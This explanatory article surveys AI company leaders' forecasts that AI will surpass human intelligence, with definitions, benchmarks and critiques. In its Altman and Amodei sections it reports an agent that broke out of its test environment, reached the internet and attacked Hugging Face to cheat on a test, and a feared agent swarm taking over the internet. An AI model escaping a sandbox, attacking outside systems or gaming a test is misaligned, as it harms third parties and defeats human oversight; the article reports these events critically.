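# Claims by AI company leaders that AI will surpass human intelligence: what they mean, how they are tested and how they are criticised

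## The claim, where it came from and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. A few companies build the most capable systems, and their leaders have predicted for years that AI will surpass human intelligence, often by about a given year. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicts that this will happen by 2030. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported both forecasts in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*.

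Some of the language has since become more urgent. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer control or understand it. Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold for the singularity or set a date for it.

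### The four parts of the claim

The claim treats intelligence as a quantity that people and machines both have, and predicts that AI will pass some threshold of it by some date. The speaker's word serves as evidence. For example, Altman wrote in *Ten years* (2025), an essay for OpenAI's anniversary, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." The threshold here is superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond the best human minds), the date is the end of 2035, and the speaker heads a company that is trying to build it.

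Anyone who calls a machine more intelligent than a person assumes that both have some quality that can be compared by amount. Speakers rarely say what that quality is, yet policy proposals now depend on this comparison. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To enforce such a limit, a government would need a way to measure people and machines on the same scale.

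The threshold is the level a machine must reach for the prediction to count as true. It could be the ability of an ordinary adult, of the best specialist in each field, or of all humanity working together, and a speaker can change it within a single conversation. Altman made the 2030 forecast in a 2025 interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying he would be very surprised if 2030 came without models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". Taken literally, that is a lower threshold than the one in the headline, because a machine could do something no person can do and still fail at things most people find easy. Altman allowed for such failures in the same interview. He also named a different marker, saying he would start to feel that the word "superintelligence" fitted once AI could make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make unaided.

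A prediction with a date can be proved wrong, though some speakers commit to their dates much more firmly than others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark's forecast gives an event, a deadline and a probability, so readers can check it later if they agree on what "fully" means. Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity gives no deadline.

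Most people who hear the claim cannot inspect an unreleased model or a company's research plans, so they judge the prediction partly by who makes it. Company leaders know things that outsiders do not. Altman, for instance, has said that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but could not release them because it lacked the data centres to run them. But he also has a product to sell and investors to persuade.

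### From Turing to the AI companies

The expectation is older than any of these companies. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing (1951) thought that machines, once they began to think, would probably soon surpass human abilities. In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quoted another remark Turing made that year: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing added that people ought to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments. The passage is conditional on machines being able to think, and Turing did not say in it how to measure "more intelligently".

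Wilks (2019) traces the idea from Turing, through the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wilks also thinks that science fiction helped to revive the idea. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms "the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and they do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.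 He also argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Most people now cite the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which a superintelligence is far better at thinking than humans are in "virtually all domains of interest". The machine must exceed humans by a wide margin and in almost every domain, so a program that is unbeatable only at chess does not qualify. The 2014 wording mentions only "humans", where the 1998 wording had "the best human brains", but superintelligence is still usually taken to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields of thought.

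Bostrom wrote the book mainly to warn that people would find such a system very hard to control. Several readers who took the warning seriously were, or soon became, leaders of AI companies. Elon Musk said publicly in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman wrote in 2015 that the book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when their field was "very unfashionable", as Hassabis later recalled in DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019). That August, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI and hesitated before saying the term. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks, though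 definitions differ on which tasks and which humans. Most AI at the time did one job, but DeepMind aimed to build general AI. Its slogan, which IBTimes UK reported after Google bought the company in 2014, was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". Hassabis and Legg remain the people most likely to speak for Google DeepMind on when AGI will arrive.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Altman and Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever its research director and Brockman its chief technology officer, and its backers committed a billion dollars. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity. The founders expected AI's limits to recede until, "in the extreme case", machines reached human performance on virtually every intellectual task. They gave no date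 and called the arrival of human-level AI hard to predict, citing the example of chess. Researchers had once thought that solving chess would lead them to the methods behind human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be mostly a search through a huge number of moves.

OpenAI made this aim more specific in its 2018 charter, which states the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition sets a threshold based on work, whereas OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term for "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the mission, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the new document focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present and on who holds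 power over AI.

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei had worked at OpenAI, and members of the founding team had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first very large language models. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. They expected AI systems to become far more capable within a decade, "possibly equaling or exceeding human level performance at most intellectual tasks". The same document acknowledges that nearly everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". Dario Amodei and Clark often speak for the company on the future of AI.

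By the mid-2020s, Bostrom's word "superintelligence" was appearing in company names. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had no product and intended to build nothing else but safe superintelligence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 under Alexandr Wang. Musk had left OpenAI years earlier and speaks for a competitor, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

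### How a model is made, and how people test it

The systems behind the recent predictions are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Companies make them by deep learning. Engineers design a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, and let a training program set the numbers instead of writing rules for each task. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After many repetitions the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires grammar, a large stock of facts and some ability to follow an argument. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt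 receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who judge which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs correctly. In 2017 a team under Amodei at OpenAI explored the use of human judgements on the toy problem of getting a simulated figure to do a backflip.

Researchers measure what a finished model can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This lets them compare models with each other and sometimes with people. A typical example is SWE-bench, which tests software engineering. The model receives a real open-source program and a real bug report, and must fix the bug with a change that passes the project's own tests. Its score is the share of problems it solves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models' scores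 rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" once models score close to 100%. It can then no longer show which of two strong models is better, so someone has to write a harder one.

Other tests express a model's ability in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person and looks for the longest ones that a model completes reliably. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Models can also become too capable for this kind of test to measure. METR found that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take people at least sixteen hours, which is near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

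Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Axios uses the term more broadly, for AI that helps to speed up AI research, and Anthropic already saw early signs of that in May 2026. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that no such system existed yet and that none was inevitable. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. OpenAI expects that within a few years the pace of progress will be determined by AI research done by AI. If that happens, the date in the claim will depend on how fast AI improves AI. Anthropic argued as early as 2023 that such feedback could make AI surpass human abilities especially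 quickly.

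## What company leaders have said, from 2015 to December 2026

### Sam Altman

Before he had a company that built AI, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In his scenario, the machine is indifferent to people rather than malicious, and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He declined to give a date. He thought self-improving software might progress slowly and then very suddenly, which made it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such a machine was "ten or one hundred years away". He also wrote that "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away", because nobody understood human intelligence well enough to judge the distance.

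Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, talked about the subject much as he wrote about it. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. He added that if he were in the White House, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should make individuals more capable. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes him contrasting this with building "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

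Altman began to give timeframes in 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI might conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. On 23 September 2024, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In the full sentence, quoted by VentureBeat, he adds that it may take longer but that he is confident of getting there. Two thousand days from that date is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

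In January 2025, Sam Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". After rumours spread that the company had already done so, he wrote on X on 20 January that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

Five months later Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back, and "takeoff" is a common name for a period in which AI improves faster and faster. The rest of the essay is calmer. Altman wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", referring to its reach, since hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. His forecasts for individual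 years were modest, and more tentative for later years. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that can work out new insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that do physical tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He gave no year for superintelligence but said humanity was close to it. He expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman made the 2030 forecast in September, in the interview with *Die Welt*. He also told the newspaper, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy before long. In his anniversary essay in December, he predicted superintelligence by the end of 2035, this time with near certainty. In April 2026 he was still writing mostly about what people stood to gain. In *Our principles*, he predicted that what people could do with AI would "dwarf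 what people could do with steam engines or electricity", but said this outcome was not guaranteed.

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an AI agent running on two of the company's models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in order to cheat on the test. Days later Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman still expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive" for the world. In September, sounding more serious, he told Axios that the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that he expected progress on safety to determine the pace of releases from then on. That month he also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards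 on the most capable AI. On 18 November he told the *New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agreed on that but not on the risks and safeguards.

Twelve days later the two men published their joint proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles:

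- AI companies should agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and should loosen the limit as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
- A company should have to show that it has enough safeguards in place before it passes each capability threshold.

The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman favour measuring with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

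They want the limit to apply even to a perfectly aligned AI (one that wants what people want) because, they argue, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they ask every leading AI company to make the same commitment. They say that careful companies fall behind without shared rules, and mention that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They also do not ask anyone to stop, and on OpenAI's site they call it "imperative to continue building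 smarter AI".

Altman made his remark about being "on the eve of the singularity" six days later, on a podcast of the investment firm a16z. He also said he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree common limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He told the hosts that this conclusion was hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept, but Sanders also quotes him as saying that the limit need not last for ever, "because I think people will get smarter". Altman had described the world as inside the singularity in July and just before it in December, but he gave no test either time for telling the two apart.

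The next day *MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who made the case more bluntly. He said rival companies "must establish a stopping point" because unchecked development could produce systems that are "generally smarter than people" and that people cannot really control. Faisal (2026) reported the interview in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*.

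### Dario Amodei

Amodei has usually named nearer dates than Altman and described the threshold in more detail. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI and describes what such systems could do for medicine, economic growth and democracy. According to Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on AI predictions, Amodei said in November 2024 that he expected superintelligence "as early as 2026".

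At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to surpass people at almost everything by about 2027. In February, after an AI summit in Paris, he compared the AI systems of 2030 to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*).

Back in Davos a year later, Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The following Monday, 26 January, he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how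 AI 'will test' humanity*).

The essay's central image is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace* that Quartz counted twelve times. Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* lists the five properties Amodei gives the inhabitants: they are smarter than the top humans in most fields, act on their own over long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies of themselves and work much faster than people. Only the first is about being smarter than a person, while the other four would make a machine more powerful than a person of equal ability.

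In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. By September he thought progress was too fast. On 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), he published a call to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents acted together and went after targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over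 the entire internet in six to twelve months.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He used "pacing" to mean taking long enough to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded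 favourably.

Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman's proposal. He wrote that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which is a claim about what AI can do now in individual fields. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and from then on would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026) describes both measures in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

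### Elon Musk

Musk has given little explanation for his dates. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He added that it would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. He had previously expected full AGI in 2029, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024).

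In February 2025, Elon Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human in the next few years, and "smarter than all humans combined" around 2029 or 2030. The same month he put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 20%, Pillay reports. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, he posted on X, "We are in the Singularity." In November he wrote that SpaceX had not used AI for a recent landing but would be using "a lot of SI" (superintelligence) in future.

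### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis disagreed with Amodei when they shared a stage in Davos in January 2026. He said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and gave an even chance of reaching it within the decade, perhaps after one or two more breakthroughs. He also spoke of AGI arriving in five to ten years. The two men differ partly because they define AGI differently. Kahn reports that, for Hassabis, AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the scientists and artists people most admire. It would have to come up with important conjectures of its own as well as prove other people's.

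In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same estimate in an October 2023 interview.

### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has emphasised who should have superintelligence more than when it will arrive. In an essay of August 2026, he wrote that it "will be among the most important technologies in history" and that he wanted to deliver it to everyone. He was surprised that other AI developers talked so much about doom. He wrote that anyone who believed AI would make most of humanity irrelevant had no reason to hurry towards it.

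Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was less optimistic than Mark Zuckerberg. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic employee had posted a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving soon. Giella (2026) quotes the post in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating such an outcome as inevitable, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. In a later post he defended Meta's safety work and noted that Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies, including Meta, to spend the vast majority of their computing power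 on serving people rather than on recursive self-improvement.

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder of DeepMind, now runs Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he announced a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", advanced abilities that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity" (quoted in Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*). His best-known timeline concerns jobs. According to a *Fortune* headline, he predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

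### Leaders who dissent

Yann LeCun disagrees more sharply than anyone else of comparable standing. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In Davos two months later he said, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (large language models). He argues that text alone cannot teach a machine to predict what happens in the physical world. He does not deny that machines could reach human level, but he thinks his competitors are building the wrong kind, and his company is trying to build another. He told the audience that his opinion had made him unpopular at Meta and that the company's exclusive focus on language models contributed to his decision to leave.

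Two chief executives have mostly avoided claiming that AI will surpass human intelligence. Asked in 2023 whether Microsoft was on a path to superintelligence, Satya Nadella answered that he was thinking far more about how everyone would benefit, and that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Sundar Pichai of Google told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Pillay noted that both avoided the language of superintelligence. However, each employs someone whose work involves talking about superintelligence or AGI.

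| Speaker | Date of statement | Threshold | Year or period named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence | None ("ten or one hundred years away") |
| Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | 2023 | Better than experts in most fields | Conceivably within ten years |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" |
| Altman | September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 |
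| Altman | December 2025 | Superintelligence | By the end of 2035 |
| Altman | July 2026 | The singularity | Already here |
| Altman | December 2026 | The singularity | Very near, no date |
| Amodei | August 2023 | Seems like a well-educated person in conversation | 2025 or 2026 |
| Amodei | November 2024 | Superintelligence | As early as 2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than people at almost everything | About 2027 |
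| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | Within two years |
| Musk | April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| Musk | February 2025 | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 or 2030 |
| Legg | October 2023 | Human-level AI | Even chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | Five to ten years |
| Suleyman | 2026 | AI automates all white-collar work | 18 months |
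| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Superintelligence | None |
| Wang | November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Soon" |
| LeCun | January 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Never, with language models alone |

### What changed over the period

OpenAI's founding documents were about AGI. Lockwood records that by 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term" and describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". Meta and Microsoft used "superintelligence" in team names, and the White House used the term in the title of its agreement with the industry, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Superintelligence is a bigger promise than AGI, and the change of term also made it easier to move on from AGI without settling whether anyone had built it. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had not built AGI. A year later, Kahn summarised Altman's position as being that AI was already beginning to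 move past AGI.

The predicted dates also moved closer, but by less than the wording suggests. In 2023 Altman said "within ten years", which meant by 2033. In 2024 he said a few thousand days, which meant the early 2030s, and in 2025 he said ten years, which meant by 2035. His outer date for superintelligence hardly moved over those three years, while his confidence rose from "conceivable" to "almost certain". The larger change came in 2026, when he stopped naming years and began to talk about the present. Musk brought his date forward by about four years in April 2024, but he also changed the threshold from full AGI to an AI smarter than any single person. The table is therefore not a single series of forecasts about one event.

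AI company leaders had warned about AI before 2026. Altman did so in 2015, and in May 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk had signed an open letter that year asking for a six-month pause. In 2026, within a few months of one another, the heads of the leading companies began to ask for limits on the systems they were racing to build. Their requests differed. Amodei wants to restrict how fast AI improves, which a government could do without deciding how intelligent a machine is. Altman and Brockman want to restrict how far AI gets ahead of people, and Altman has since asked for a speed limit as well. Zuckerberg's request concerns how companies divide up their computing power, and he wants as many people as possible to have the resulting superintelligence.

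## What it would mean for AI to surpass human intelligence

Musk predicts an AI smarter than any one human, while Amodei predicts one that beats people at almost everything. These are different events and could happen years apart. The phrase "surpass human intelligence" doesn't specify which people the AI must beat, at how many tasks, or whether those people may use AI themselves. It also doesn't specify whether the AI must think better than people or only faster and in greater numbers. By the least demanding definition, AI surpassed people decades ago, while by the most demanding it may never do so. Every definition assumes that some comparison between people and machines makes sense, which is a separate problem.

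### Which people, at which tasks, with what help

Surpassing human intelligence usually means, at a minimum, surpassing the ordinary adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term AGI for a system at about the human median on most cognitive tasks. The paper, written mostly by people who work at Google DeepMind, sets a far higher threshold for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with much newer technology might win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

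Matching the best expert in each field is a threshold somewhere in between. Nobody is the best at everything, so a machine that only equalled the best chemist at chemistry, the best novelist at fiction and so on through every field would be more able overall than any individual who has ever lived.

Machines have long been better than any human at some tasks, such as arithmetic and chess. "Most tasks" is harder to define, because it depends on what counts as one task and how much weight each task gets. Weighting tasks by hours worked gives a different answer from weighting them by wages. AI's abilities are also uneven (researchers call them "jagged"), so a model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another that looks similar. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things when it arrives, because current models already surpass people at many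 things but lack generality.

People also become more capable as their tools improve, so Genewein and colleagues compare AI with people whose technology stops at a fixed date. They considered another definition, under which superintelligence arrives once AI alone does as well as the same AI working with a large group of people. They rejected it, partly because it might set the threshold much higher and partly because readers might conclude from it that people would be obsolete. Even at that point, they argue, people would still have to direct the AI's work towards things that people want.

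Machines can surpass people through speed or numbers, without thinking better. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes between an intellect that thinks better than people, one that thinks like a person but much faster, and a large number of lesser intellects that work well together. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its operator can pause it, restart it and copy it with everything it has learned. Copies also become cheaper to run. If the computing cost of a given job falls fourfold each year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative assumption, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They think this alone could turn much mental work into a commodity, even if nobody builds a smarter model.

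### How the companies define the threshold

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely without supervision and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written for Google DeepMind, reviews this definition and eight others. Its authors liked that OpenAI's definition concerns what a machine can do, not how it does it, and that economic value offers something to measure. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. Morris and colleagues also thought the definition implied that a system must be in use before it counts, although the law or ethical objections might keep a capable system out of use. The wording does not exclude manual work, a large part of any economy, but they doubted that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company had closed its robotics division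 in 2021.

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the companies needed a way to tell when it did. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the terms from 2019 onwards. An unpublished 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they dropped the clause, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

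Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A very intelligent system could also fail a profit test if a competitor sold something similar for less.

Altman has since lost interest in the term AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 2024 he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and doubted that people would even agree on the year it arrived. By 2025 he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

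Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and uses "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Adolescence of Technology* describe it in the same words, as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and do so better than the most capable people in the world. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

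This definition combines quality, speed and numbers, but its parts are not equally strict. A model that beats Nobel laureates in "most" fields may still be weak in a few. The remote work requirement allows no exceptions, because it covers everything from directing experiments to making videos. A model could therefore meet the first requirement years before the second. Amodei also writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and does not guarantee results. In his view, even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and could not predict a chaotic system much further ahead than people can.

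Legg starts from a much lower threshold. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His "full AGI" covers the entire range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI and ranks superintelligence above both.

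The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, thinks that beating ordinary people is too easy a test. In 2022 he proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Untrained people could not pass two of these, and Marcus recalls that others in the field found his criteria reasonable at the time. He accuses Legg of changing the standard and denies having done so himself.

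Hassabis wants something close to Legg's full AGI, and he has suggested a test for it, which the *Free Press Journal* described in October 2026. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by the end of 1915. The cut-off is needed because a model that has read modern physics can repeat the theory without discovering it. But the test would be hard to run, because far less text exists from before 1911 than companies now use for training, and a few later documents in the training data could invalidate the result. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail this test. Passing it would be strong evidence of scientific originality, but very little evidence of whether the model could do an ordinary job.

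### Definitions that come with a score

Morris and colleagues proposed grading AI systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in it.

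The levels apply separately to narrow systems, which do one job, and general ones, which must perform at a given level on most of a wide range of tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. They left out physical tasks and required the ability to learn new skills. They placed Legg's description of AGI at the competent level and the definition in OpenAI's charter two steps higher, at the exceptional level. Legg and Altman could therefore agree about everything a particular model can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

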